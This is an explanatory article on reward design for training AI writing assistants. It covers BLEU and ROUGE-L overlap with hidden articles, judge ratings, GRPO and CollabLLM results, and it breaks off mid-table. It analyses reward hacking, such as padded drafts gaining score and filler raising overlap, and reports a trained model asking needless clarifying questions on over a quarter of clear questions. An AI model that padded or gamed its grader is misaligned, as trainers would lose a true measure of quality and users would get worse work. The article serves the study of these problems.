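# Language-Model Judges and Hidden Targets as Graders of Collaborative Writing and Design

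## How a finished document or design becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to train a language-model assistant. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but writing and design have no such check. A person who wants help with a cover letter or a bakery's home page exchanges messages with the assistant, looks at drafts, and ends up with a finished product, called the artifact. After the conversation ends, a grader computes a single score, called the terminal reward, which is used to train the assistant. The grader can be a formula, an image model or another language model.

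In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained assistants on mathematics, programming and writing. In mathematics, a conversation receives a reward of 1 if the assistant shows an answer equivalent to the known one, and 0 otherwise. In programming, the reward is the share of automatic tests that the submitted code passes. They had no comparable check for writing, so they measured how much wording the document shares with a published article that the assistant never sees. That article is not the only correct answer. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out that an open-ended request can have several valid outputs, and each may meet some parts of the request and miss others. For example, a bakery's home page can lead with the opening hours or a photograph of the bread, and which is better depends on who visits the page and why.

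Collaborative writing and design tasks have no answer key, so researchers score the finished work in two ways. One is to hide an existing document or design from the assistant and treat it as what the user wants. This score is reference-based because it rises as the assistant's work gets closer to the hidden target, but it penalises good work that happens to differ from the target. The other is to prompt or train a language model, called a judge, to rate the work. The judge's score is reference-free if it has no target for comparison, but training on it teaches the assistant the judge's preferences. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) warns that optimising any imperfect reward invites reward hacking, where the score rises without improvement in what it was supposed to measure, and gives wordiness as a standard example.

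### One training episode

Suppose the hidden target is a 700-word article in which a nurse explains how she learned to sleep after night shifts. A second language model, the simulated user, plays the nurse because training requires far too many conversations for paid volunteers. Zeng and colleagues' settings for the writing task imply roughly 30,000 practice conversations in one training run (208 steps, 36 requests a step, four conversations a request).

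*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives its simulated user typical instructions. The simulated user sees the goal document and the conversation so far. It is told to start with a vague request, put in little effort, make occasional mistakes, and never copy from the document. When it is satisfied, or decides that the assistant cannot help further, it sends a fixed phrase that ends the chat. So the nurse might open by asking only for "something about sleeping after night shifts". The assistant has not been told that the writer is a nurse, that she wants the piece in the first person, or that half of it should be about her failed experiments with blackout curtains. It can ask her for such details, or guess and let her correct the draft.

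Other simulated users know less. Zeng and colleagues' simulated user works from the author's notes and a target length. It answers each question with the minimum fact needed and, when shown a draft, names the single most important fault. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) guides its simulated user with a summary of the article. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which studies whether simulated users can reliably stand in for people, includes a prompt built on a user profile with a document type, a goal and a length. These choices limit what the assistant can find out. If the simulated user has only a summary and the grader has the full article, no question will recover a detail the summary leaves out, so part of the score depends on luck.

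When the conversation ends, the finished document or design must be extracted from the transcript. This step, called artifact extraction, can be difficult because an assistant may write an introduction in its second message, a conclusion in its fourth, and a corrected introduction in its fifth. Wang and colleagues have a language model merge all revisions into one document, leave out any content the user supplied, and return an empty string if the assistant only asked questions. An assistant that interviews the nurse for five turns and never drafts anything therefore has nothing to score. Excluding the user's content keeps the assistant from getting credit for text that the simulated user happened to provide. However, the graded text can then differ from the document a real person would end up with, since people contribute paragraphs of their own. Zeng and colleagues avoid the merging problem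 by requiring the assistant to label its own final draft.

The grader then scores the extracted text, and the score is used to slightly adjust the policy, meaning the model being trained. An open-source script for this kind of training, verl's *Recipe* (2025), generates responses, simulates the conversations that follow, computes the reward, and updates the model. The grader is a setting in that script, so replacing the accuracy score used for mathematics with a word-overlap score for documents requires changing only one line.

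### The reward with and without a target

Wu and colleagues write the part of the reward that concerns the task itself in a general form, which in slightly simplified notation is

R = S(Extract(t), y)

Here t is the conversation, Extract(t) is the artifact recovered from it, y is the hidden target, and S is a function that measures how well the two agree. (Their full reward also subtracts a penalty for long conversations and adds a judge's rating of how interactive the assistant was.) For documents, S is often BLEU, a formula that counts shared words and phrases; for web pages, it can be a measure of how similar two images are. S can also be a language-model judge, as in a medical task that Wang and colleagues include, where the judge compares the assistant's diagnosis and advice with the correct ones. A judge can therefore work with or without a target, although in writing and design it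 usually has none, and graders that do have a target are usually formulas.

Take y away and the formula becomes

R = S(Extract(t), x)

where x is whatever the judge receives in its place: the request, the conversation, or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria to score one by one. In one comparison experiment Wu and colleagues prompted a judge of this sort to read the user's intent, the earlier conversation and a new response, and to rate the response from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the intent, how useful it was and how clear.

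Dropping the target removes an obvious unfairness, because a moving, well-organised article on night-shift sleep can now score well even if it shares few phrases with the nurse's own. But the target was also the grader's source of information about this particular user. Under a reference-based score, an assistant that never learns about the blackout curtains will probably leave them out and lose points, so it has a reason to ask. A judge that sees only the conversation and the draft cannot tell that the draft lacks a detail nobody mentioned. Unless x contains the user's private wishes, the assistant gets less reward for finding them out and is rewarded mostly for text that looks good in answer to a vague request.

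How much a target helps also depends on which of its features the grader uses. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on 10,000 open-ended requests with several different rewards and averaged the results over five instruction-following benchmarks. Training with random scores as the reward gave an average of 11.0. Rewarding word overlap with a model-written reference answer gave 23.8, well below the 28.8 from a reward model (a network trained on people's or models' preferences to output a score) and the 28.3 from a judge with a rubric. Their own reward also uses references, and it reached 31.1. It looks for key terms from the reference in roughly the right order and runs short programs that check features such as length and formatting. When a request has three references, it credits the best match for each key point, so a draft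 doesn't have to resemble any single reference throughout.

That is decent evidence against using raw word overlap as a training signal, but weaker evidence about the hidden-target task. Jiang and colleagues trained on single requests, with no simulated user whose private wishes the model had to discover, and language models score most of the benchmarks they used.

### The hidden-document game

The hidden-goal set-up goes back to *Interactive Text Generation* by Faltings, Galley and colleagues (2023), four of whom later worked on CollabLLM. The paper describes a game in which an agent and a user take turns changing a draft that starts out blank. Only the user has the goal document G. Each round, the user looks at the agent's latest draft A. If the closeness score s(A; G) exceeds 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerance, the user is satisfied and the game stops. Otherwise the user changes the draft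 slightly toward G, and the agent writes a new version. The result is described by how close the last draft came to G and how many rounds it took.

The simulated user was a program that aligned the draft with the goal text and inserted, deleted or replaced a few words. The texts were single sentences from news summaries, at most 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The agent learned by imitating an expert that output the goal text, G, rather than by reinforcement learning. This is possible only because the goal text is available during training. Later systems kept this setup but replaced the word edits with chat and the imitation with a reward at the end of the interaction.

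The main experiment always gave the agent six word edits from the user and varied their timing. Spreading the edits over three rounds, so that the agent could respond in between, scored about 7 percentage points higher on BLEU than giving all six at once. Crowd workers then compared the outputs for 1,000 test sentences. They preferred the interactive version for closeness in meaning to the goal text in 53.5% of judgements, and the one-shot version in 36.9%. They preferred the one-shot version for fluency, by 44.0% to 40.9%. The fluency gap is small and the statistical support for it modest, but this is an early case of text moving closer to its target while its prose got slightly worse, which a grader measuring only one of the two would have missed.

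Faltings and colleagues note that the game could use several goal documents, or could replace s(A; G) with a general score that involves no goal document. They suggest thinking of this general score as the user's utility function. A judge's rating can serve as this score only to the extent that it tracks what the user would value.

### From four scores to an update

A score of 0.38 means little alone. It may be excellent for one article and poor for another. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, handles this by comparing attempts at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics, and *Writing-Zero* (2025) is among the works that apply it to writing. The policy holds several conversations that start from the same request, and each gets an advantage:

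advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the assistant's words in a conversation more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An older method, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. To keep the changes small, training caps how much a single update can gain from shifting the probability of any word and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

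Suppose four conversations with the nurse score 0.30, 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42. The average is 0.36 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.052. Now suppose the grader has a length bias, meaning it tends to score longer text higher even when the extra length adds nothing, and it adds 0.05 to the second conversation's score because that draft is padded.

| Conversation | Score | Advantage | Score with length bonus | Advantage with length bonus |
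|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | −1.16 | 0.30 | −1.42 |
| Second (padded) | 0.34 | −0.39 | 0.39 | +0.34 |
| Third | 0.38 | +0.39 | 0.38 | +0.15 |
| Fourth | 0.42 | +1.16 | 0.42 | +0.93 |

The bonus makes training reinforce the padded draft, which it would otherwise discourage, and reinforce it more strongly than the better third draft. Any bonus above about 0.027 changes the sign from negative to positive. The exact figures depend on which standard deviation is used. Zeng and colleagues, who also use groups of four, divide by the sample standard deviation, as here. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the formula with the population standard deviation. Under that formula, the bonus would move the second conversation from −0.45 to +0.39.

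A grader that adds 0.05 to every draft does no harm, because the average rises by the same amount. Errors do damage when they favour one draft over another. If all four drafts are equally padded, the comparison does not reward shorter writing, and the best of four poor drafts still earns a positive advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences, so a tiny bias matters most when the drafts are nearly tied. If the four scores had been ten times closer together, a bonus of 0.005 to one draft would have had the same effect as a bonus of 0.05.

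In the standard form, every token the assistant wrote in a conversation receives the same advantage, so the update for the second conversation reinforces its padding along with whatever the assistant asked in its first message, whether or not that was useful. Wang and colleagues object that this ignores the order of events, and one version of their method divides the final score among the turns according to an estimate of what each contributed. The score still comes from the grader, so if 0.05 of it came from padding, the method divides that 0.05 among the turns too.

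## CollabLLM and documents scored by word overlap with a hidden article

Developers usually train assistants on ratings of single replies. A clarifying question tends to get a low rating because it delivers nothing yet, so the model learns to guess what the user wants and start writing. Wu and colleagues designed CollabLLM to reward a reply for what it leads to later in the conversation. Their work won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They trained on mathematics, programming and writing. In the writing task, the hidden target is a published article, and the formula that grades the document comes from machine translation.

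### A user who can see the article

For the test, Wu and colleagues sampled 100 articles from the blogging site Medium and summarised each into a description of the writing job. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the user and can see the full article. Before each message, it writes down the assistant's current draft and its own thoughts, and its prompt suggests thinking about how the draft differs from the article. The assistant receives only the message. If a draft leaves out the nurse's blackout curtains, the simulated user can notice and complain.

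The article is therefore both the source of the user's complaints and the text the draft is scored against. This keeps the task coherent, since an assistant that listens to the user should write a draft closer to the article. But if the simulated user copies out a sentence despite its instructions, the assistant can paste it into the draft and gain overlap without having understood anything. In later work with hidden articles, Zeng and colleagues explicitly told their simulated user never to dictate whole sentences.

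### How BLEU scores a draft

In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM proposed scoring a machine translation by its closeness to professional translations. For runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words, known as n-grams, their formula computes a precision, pₙ, which is the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference text. Each n-gram is credited only as many times as it appears in the reference. For example, if a translation is the word "the" repeated seven times and the reference is "The cat is on the mat", which contains "the" twice, the one-word precision is 2/7 rather than 7/7.

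BLEU combines the four precisions and then adjusts for length:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here c is the number of words in the draft and r is the number in the reference. BP is the brevity penalty, which keeps very short drafts from scoring too high. Without it, a draft consisting only of "of the" would have perfect precision against any reference that contains that phrase. Scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100.

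Suppose the nurse's article contains the sentence "I hung blackout curtains in March and slept no better". One draft shortens this to "I hung blackout curtains and slept no better", which loses the date. Another keeps every fact but rewords the sentence as "In March I put up blackout curtains, and my sleep was no better". The matches, ignoring capitals and punctuation, are as follows.

| Length of run | Shortened sentence | Full paraphrase |
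|---|---|---|
| One word | 8 of 8 | 8 of 13 |
| Two words | 6 of 7 | 3 of 12 |
| Three words | 4 of 6 | 0 of 11 |
| Four words | 2 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The shortened sentence has a combined precision of 0.69. It has eight words against the article's ten, so its brevity penalty is e^(−0.25), or 0.78, and its BLEU score is 0.54. The paraphrase scores 0 because the formula multiplies the precisions and two of them are zero. Programs that score single texts often use smoothing to avoid such zeros. A simple version adds one to the matches and to the total at each length. This raises the paraphrase to 0.20 and the shortened sentence to 0.58, so the shortened sentence still scores much higher even though it is less complete.

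Over a whole article the zeros mostly disappear, since any two long texts share a few runs like "at the end of", but the score stays low. A faithful paraphrase with precisions of, say, 50%, 12%, 3% and 1% would score about 0.07.

Papineni and colleagues knew that BLEU penalizes good rewording. In their example, a system writes "East Asian economy" when all the references have "economy of East Asia", and so loses the longer matches. They accepted this because BLEU only had to agree with human judgement on average, over a large test set with translators of different styles. CollabLLM uses BLEU to reward individual conversations, each scored against one article by one author, so these mismatches are much less likely to average out. A translator also has a source text that determines what each sentence should say, while someone writing about night shifts can put almost anything in the second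 paragraph.

### What BLEU does with short and padded drafts

If a draft has 300 words and the article has 500, the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 500/300), or about 0.51, so the draft loses nearly half its score even if every word is right. An overlong draft gets no separate penalty, but it loses precision because the extra words add to the total without adding matches. This is clearest when a draft consists of the article's own text plus filler that matches nothing.

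| Draft, scored against a 500-word article | Brevity penalty | Precision | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 300 words of the article | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Those 300 words plus 200 of filler | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Those 300 words plus 400 of filler | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| The whole article | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The whole article plus 200 words of filler | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

So padding lowers the BLEU score only once the draft is longer than the article. Adding 200 words of filler to a 300-word draft raises its score. The same holds for any draft that is too short, because each filler word changes the logarithm of the score by roughly r/c² − 1/c, where c is the draft's length and r is the article's, and this is positive as long as c is below r. BLEU doesn't have a length bias in the usual sense, but it does reward drafts for getting closer to the length of the hidden article, even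 if the added words have no value.

### Does overlap track quality at all?

Despite these problems, BLEU can match human preferences almost as often as strong reward models do. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) took 889 requests for which real users had compared two chatbot answers, and checked how often BLEU gave the higher score to the answer the user preferred. With five model-written reference answers, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time, compared with about 77% for two strong reward models and 65.1% for picking the longer answer. With a single reference, agreement was still above 72% when a strong model wrote it, but only 60.9% when a very weak model did. Agreement also dropped as the difference in length between the references and the answers grew.

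Chang and colleagues later trained models with BLEU as the only reward. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.3 on four judge-scored benchmarks before training, 44.6 after training with BLEU and 45.9 after training with a reward model. Two co-authors then compared 120 pairs of outputs without knowing which model wrote which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's output at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, the other in 52.5%. Jiang and colleagues got a much worse result from word overlap. Part of the difference may come from the training data, since Chang and colleagues picked the requests on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU.

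This carries over only partly to a hidden article. The references in *BLEUBERI* answer a request that the model can read in full, and good answers to a factual question tend to share names, numbers and formatting. The nurse's article, however, is one person's account of her own life. An assistant can ask questions and learn that she bought the curtains in March, but it can't deduce from that how she worded the sentence.

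### A judge for the conversation

For the writing task, the whole reward that Wu and colleagues give a conversation is

R = BLEU − min(λ × tokens, 1) + J

The middle term is a penalty for the number of tokens the user has to read and write, capped at 1. J is a language-model judge's rating of how interactive the assistant was, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The judge's prompt reserves the top mark, 3 out of 3, for an assistant that is very engaging, asks all the relevant questions and clearly addresses the user's needs. An assistant that asks few relevant questions gets a 1. The document itself is scored only by word overlap, so no part of the reward measures whether it is well written.

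The three parts of the reward have very different weight in practice. For documents λ is 0.0001, a fifth of its value for mathematics and programming, because documents vary a lot in length and a larger penalty would often hit the cap. The verl training script, which CollabLLM's first author worked on, uses the same token weight in its example and gives the task score and the interactivity rating a weight of 1 each. With those weights, one BLEU point adds 0.01 to the reward, which offsets the penalty for 100 tokens. A complete redraft of a 500-word article takes perhaps 650 tokens, so it has to raise BLEU by about 6.5 points to offset its penalty. If the rescaling is linear, one step on the judge's three-point scale changes the reward by 0.5, as much as 50 BLEU points.

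### Crediting a question for a later draft

A message that only asks a question contains no document, so BLEU gives it zero. To reward useful questions, CollabLLM estimates where each reply leads. The program takes the conversation up to that reply, lets the assistant and the simulated user carry on, and scores the extended conversation with R. It does this several times and averages:

value of a reply = average of R over simulated continuations

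Wu and colleagues call this the multiturn-aware reward. Ideally each continuation would run until the conversation ended, but that takes too much computation, so they use three continuations per reply and stop each one after at most two further turns.

Suppose the assistant could answer the nurse's first request with a draft, or ask what she tried before something worked. The continuations after the immediate draft score 0.84, 0.90 and 0.81, and those after the question score 1.00, 0.92 and 1.05, because she mentions the curtains and they end up in the draft. The averages are 0.85 and 0.99, so training favours the question. Scoring each reply this way is more precise than giving every word in the conversation the same advantage, as standard GRPO does. But a question gets no credit for a benefit that arrives after the two-turn window, and the 0.99 is too high if real people would answer the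 question less helpfully than the simulated user does.

A programming example from Wu and colleagues shows how scoring a reply by simulated continuations of the conversation differs from asking a judge about the reply alone. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives complete code, with extra steps the user didn't ask for. The other asks which splitting tool to use and how to handle errors. A judge rating helpfulness preferred the code, which Wu and colleagues put down to its more rounded appearance. Both replies scored zero on the automatic tests, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored higher in the simulated continuations, where it led to a correct program.

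To build the training data, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o play the assistant, sampled several replies at each turn and ranked them by this reward. The document set has 500 training examples and 2,303 turns. The replies they kept averaged 0.312 and those they rejected averaged 0.246. The gap is a little over half the standard deviation within either group, so the preference was real but noisy. They used the data to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, in four ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the top-ranked replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two replies to the same conversation. Online DPO continues training the DPO model on pairs it generates itself, and PPO continues from the SFT model.

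### Results with simulated users

The base model is Llama-3.1-8B without this training, and the proactive version is the same model prompted to ask clarifying questions. Wu and colleagues report the first three columns below. The last column combines them using the reward formula, and is approximate because the token column counts only what the assistant wrote.

| Assistant | BLEU | Interactivity | Tokens (thousands) | Approximate reward |
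|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.2 | 46 | 2.49 | 0.53 |
| Proactive prompt | 35.0 | 62 | 2.18 | 0.75 |
| SFT | 35.2 | 68 | 2.21 | 0.81 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 82 | 2.15 | 0.97 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 78 | 2.00 | 0.97 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 92 | 2.00 | 1.09 |

PPO has the highest BLEU, 1.7 points above online DPO, so it is the better assistant if the aim is to get close to the hidden article. Online DPO has the highest interactivity, which puts it ahead on the combined reward. The reward rises by about 0.56 from the base model to online DPO, with 0.46 of that coming from the judge's rating and less than 0.05 from BLEU. Going by these figures, the system learns mostly from the judge's opinion of its conversation rather than from the hidden article.

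The 18.5% gain in task performance that the paper reports is an average over three tasks. For documents the gain over the proactive prompt is 5.1%, and larger gains in mathematics and programming raise the average. Prompting alone adds 2.8 BLEU points, more than the further 1.8 points that online DPO adds. The test set has 100 articles and the table gives no margins of error, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

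The absolute scores are also puzzling. In Papineni and colleagues' test, a human translator working from the source text scored 25.7 against two references. Here a small model that has not been shown the article scores 32.2 against one reference. The two set-ups are too different to compare well. Smoothing can also raise scores, as could phrases leaked by the simulated user, and Llama's original training data may have included some of these public articles. The scores are safer for comparing the assistants with each other than for judging how close any of them came to the nurse's article.

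Wu and colleagues also tried six rewards on the document task. Three used simulated continuations of different lengths. The other three scored only the immediate reply, and one of these was just a judge's rating of helpfulness. The rewards that used continuations did best, but all six models had BLEU scores between about 36.5 and 37.3. The model trained only on the judge's rating therefore came within one point of the best, even though the judge never compared the draft with the hidden article. One possible reason is that much of the improvement comes from imitating GPT-4o, whichever reward is used to pick the replies. Either way, the result is weak support for the idea that the assistant learned something from the hidden article that it could not have learned from a judge.

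A reward for asking questions can also produce too many of them. Wu and colleagues took the version trained on programming and tested it on questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the base model. But it gave a direct answer to only 72.3% of the clear ones, down from 90.4%. They describe accuracy on clear questions as still high, but users might disagree, because the model asked for unnecessary clarification on more than a quarter of them.

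### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM with 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $10 per conversation. Each participant got a random document type (a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement) and chose a topic from a list. They answered at least six planning questions, such as who the detective is in a cyberpunk mystery, to form a rough idea of the piece. Then they wrote a document, ideally of 200 to 500 words, with one of three unnamed assistants: the base model, the proactive version or CollabLLM. Participants had to complete at least eight exchanges and were asked to share their notes gradually. They rated the interaction every three exchanges, and at the end they rated the document and the whole experience from 1 to 10.

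People rated the documents they wrote with CollabLLM 8.50 on average, and 56.9% gave theirs a 9 or 10, compared with 39.3% for the base model. CollabLLM users also spent 10.4% less time than people with the base model and 15.6% less than people with the proactive version. Ratings of the base model fell between the sixth and ninth exchanges, while ratings of CollabLLM rose.

The results are encouraging, but the groups were small. The percentages match 33 of 58 people for CollabLLM and 24 of 61 for the base model. The gap of 17.6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so it could be due to chance. The paper's abstract reports a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction, which appears to be the same gap. The difference nearly disappears when "good" ratings are included, with 91.4% of people rating CollabLLM's document at least "good" and 88.5% rating the base model's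 that highly.

Participants' comments help explain the scores. One liked that the assistant asked questions, "making you think of things you never thought of". Another, quoted on the project's website, reported having to do less editing to make the text personal. But Wu and colleagues summarise the complaints about CollabLLM as occasional blandness, out-of-date information and extra effort to personalise the output, and one person had to repeat information already given. Neither an interactivity rating nor a token penalty would detect blandness, and BLEU would detect it only where the hidden article used the same vivid words that a less bland document would have used.

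The study supports the fairly specific claim that people who write on a topic from a list enjoy working with an assistant trained this way and tend to think well of what they produce. The eight-exchange minimum may have helped the trained assistant's ratings. Someone satisfied with the base model's second draft still had six exchanges to fill, and an assistant that asks good questions makes better use of them. The minimum also prevented any assistant from saving time by finishing in three exchanges.

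It is harder to judge whether the documents served their purpose. The instructions encouraged participants to make something useful in their own lives, but also let them write a personal statement for a fictional character. No admissions officers or blog readers saw the documents. Only the participants rated them, after spending about half an hour writing them, so an 8.5 may partly reflect how they felt about that half hour. Participants worked from rough notes rather than a hidden article, so the study had no BLEU scores to compare with the ratings. This leaves open whether the PPO model's extra 1.7 points of overlap would have made anyone like their document more.

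## Two later experiments on the hidden-article task

CollabLLM's reward combined word overlap with a judge's rating of the conversation, and most of the improvement came from the rating. Two 2026 papers train on the same collection of Medium articles without a judge's rating. Their rewards are overlap with the hidden article minus a small penalty for length or effort, so they show more clearly what an assistant learns when the reward is almost entirely overlap. Chang and colleagues note that researchers have historically been wary of such rewards because word matching is easy to game. Overlap rose substantially in both papers, but in one of them most of the gain came without any reply from the user.

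### Higher overlap from much less text

In work presented at ICML 2026, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. A larger Qwen model played the user, and the assistant could send up to five messages per conversation. The reward was BLEU minus a fixed penalty for each token the assistant wrote.

Their simplest training method is RLOO, a close relative of GRPO. It samples eight conversations for each request and computes each conversation's advantage by subtracting the average score of the other seven from its own. If one conversation scores 0.42 and the others average 0.34, its advantage is 0.08.

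This raised BLEU from 24.97 to 37.35 and cut the assistant's output per conversation from about 2,400 tokens to 420, or roughly 315 words, which is enough for one short article and perhaps a question. In the sample conversations that Wang and colleagues print, the assistant rewrites the whole document after every comment, producing four versions. Dropping those rewrites would explain much of the reduction. But the paper doesn't report the average number of turns, so the trained assistant may have asked a brief question first or may have stopped consulting the user altogether.

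The size of the token penalty is also unclear. The paper's text gives 0.000005 per token, which would subtract 1.2 BLEU points from the untrained assistant's score for its 2,400 tokens. But the results table lists a BLEU of 24.97 and a combined score of 12.93. That 12-point difference implies a penalty of about 0.00005, ten times higher, and the other rows are consistent with this value. At the higher rate, cutting the output to 420 tokens adds about 10 points to the combined score, nearly as much as the 12.4-point rise in BLEU, compared with one point at the lower rate. The table describes the evaluation, so the training runs may have used either value. The value matters because a large penalty gives the assistant a strong incentive to keep conversations short whether or not it has understood the user.

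### Dividing the score among turns

Like standard GRPO, RLOO in this form credits every turn equally. *EIBench* (2026), which studies assistants that manage a user's emotions, points out that a single final reward doesn't show which turn helped or hurt. Wang and colleagues tested several ways of dividing the score among the turns.

One of the two experiments uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as a judge. It reads the conversation and the hidden article, then gives each turn a share of the credit between 0 and 1, with the shares adding up to 1. The reward for a turn is its share times the document's final BLEU score. A judge biased toward polished prose could therefore give too much credit to a smooth draft and too little to the question that made it possible, but it could not raise the total reward. *CriticSearch* (2025) uses a similar method for assistants that search for information, in which a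 fixed model is given the correct answer and labels each search action good or bad.

Wang and colleagues' own method, Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization, learns the shares from the final scores. It uses a second network, which starts as a copy of the assistant. Training adjusts this network so that it gives higher probability than a frozen copy to the wording of conversations that end with high BLEU, and lower probability to the wording of those that end badly. For each turn, the method adds up the differences in log probability over all the words and multiplies by a constant, which gives a raw value r. In the normalised version, the share of turn k is then

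share of turn k = exp(rₖ / 0.4) / sum of exp(rⱼ / 0.4) over all turns j

Suppose the assistant asks the nurse what she tried, writes a draft, and then corrects a small error. If these turns have raw values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, their shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the final document scores 0.40, the question receives 0.266, the draft 0.098 and the correction 0.036.

The results with RLOO were as follows.

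| How the score reaches the turns | BLEU | Tokens | BLEU minus token charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.97 | 2,400 | 12.93 |
| Whole score to every turn | 37.35 | 420 | 35.34 |
| Random shares | 37.81 | 860 | 33.45 |
| Judge's shares | 42.34 | 1,040 | 37.20 |
| Learned shares | 44.83 | 1,040 | 39.59 |

The random shares, which serve as a control, barely improve on giving the whole score to every turn, so the judge's five-point gain probably depends on which turns it credits. The advantage is less certain with other training methods. With GRPO, the judge's shares raised BLEU from 39.33 to 42.47, but the deduction for extra text grew by slightly more, and the combined score fell from 37.28 to 37.15. The learned shares scored a little higher, at 37.86.

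The higher scores came with more than twice as much text as the run without shares, so they may not reflect better collaboration. An assistant that writes 420 tokens in total can't produce a long document, and BLEU penalises a document shorter than its target. The additional tokens could be questions, second drafts made after feedback, or a longer first draft. Average turn counts would help to distinguish these possibilities.

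Dividing the score can also favour drafting at once because, by the published formula, training compares first turns with first turns. If another conversation consists of a single draft that scores 0.37, that draft gets the full 0.37, while the question to the nurse gets only 0.266 even though it led to a better document. Still, dividing the score evidently didn't stop the assistant from writing more.

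There is some evidence that the learned shares pick out the right turns. Three human experts marked the best and worst turn in 32 conversations, and the learned shares matched 48 of their 64 choices. Guessing would match about 16, and Gemini 3.0 Pro, a much larger model from Google, matched 58. In one conversation, the user wants an announcement about a cryptocurrency project called Singular. The first draft wrongly describes Singular as an incubation programme for digital identity products. The user replies only that there has been a mix-up and asks for a different focus. The user explains after the second draft that Singular is a "yield farming protocol" and, after the third, names tokens the announcement should mention. The experts chose the first draft as the worst and the fourth, which has the correct facts, as the best.

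That conversation is a fair example of feedback improving a document. It scored 0.19, while another conversation from the same request, in which the assistant invented a blockchain, scored 0.09. But the simulated user volunteered the facts after seeing flawed drafts, rather than in answer to the assistant's questions, and a real client might just have given up.

### Counting words in the same order

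Zeng and colleagues tackled the same task with a different measure of overlap, ROUGE-L F1. It finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occur in the same order in both texts. Other words can come between them. If a draft has 400 words, the article has 500 and the longest common subsequence has 90, then

precision = 90 / 400 = 0.225

recall = 90 / 500 = 0.18

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.20

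The F1 score is also twice the length of the subsequence divided by the combined length of the two texts, here 180/900.

ROUGE-L penalizes rewording less than BLEU does. The nurse's sentence "I hung blackout curtains in March and slept no better" and the paraphrase "In March I put up blackout curtains, and my sleep was no better" share the subsequence "I blackout curtains and no better". The score is 12/23, or 0.52, where unsmoothed BLEU gave 0. But ROUGE-L also counts matching words that don't belong to the same thought. Over several hundred words, even texts on different subjects will share a long subsequence of words like "the", "and", "I" and "to".

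Extra words therefore raise the score as long as their match rate is more than half the current F1 score. Adding 100 words to the 400-word draft raises its score if more than 10 of them extend the common subsequence. With 12 matches, the score becomes 204/1,000, or 0.204. The draft's existing words match at a rate of 22.5 in 100, so the new ones can be much less relevant and still raise the score. All of Zeng and colleagues' average writing scores are below 0.20, and at that level extra words help even if only one in ten matches.

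### Asking, drafting and predicting the reply

Zeng and colleagues' method, Collaborative Theory of Mind, trains an assistant to predict what the user will say about a draft and to revise the draft before showing it. They used Qwen3-8B as the assistant and Qwen3-32B as the user, with up to six rounds per conversation. In each round the assistant writes a short private plan and chooses one of three actions:

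- Ask: send the user a question.
- Draft: write a complete document, revise it privately if necessary, and show it.
- Commit: submit the last draft the user saw and end the conversation.

When the assistant chooses to draft, it first writes a version hidden from the user, then writes the reply it expects from the user. That reply counts as satisfied or unsatisfied according to a fixed list of phrases. A question mark, or a word such as "add" or "instead", counts as dissatisfaction. The assistant then rewrites the draft and predicts again, up to three times, before showing it. If it expects the nurse to complain that the blackout curtains are missing, it can add them before she sees the draft, but only if she has already mentioned them. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that when only the user knows a fact, predicting the reply means guessing, and the better choice is to ask.

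The correct answer for training each prediction is the simulated user's reply to the draft. For discarded drafts, which the user never saw, the program asks the simulated user after the conversation ends how it would have replied. Training then raises the probability the assistant assigns to these replies, alongside ordinary GRPO on the final score. Prediction training provides a signal for every word, while GRPO has one number per conversation, so Zeng and colleagues cap the influence of prediction training at half that of GRPO in each update.

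The assistant did learn to predict replies. In writing, the word overlap between predicted and actual replies rose from 10.5 to 35.8 on a 100-point scale. An assistant trained without the prediction part scored 15.8. A judge that compared meaning also preferred the predictions of the assistant trained to predict, by 41.7 to 33.0. The highest word overlap, 42.5, came at the first checkpoint, about a quarter of the way through training.

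### Most of the gain without a reply

Zeng and colleagues tested each assistant on 117 articles, with one conversation per article. "Plain GRPO" below means GRPO with a simple prompt and no hidden drafts or predictions. Scores are ROUGE-L F1 times 100, with standard errors.

| Assistant | Score | Turns | Visible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.69 ± 0.36 | 1.00 | 259 |
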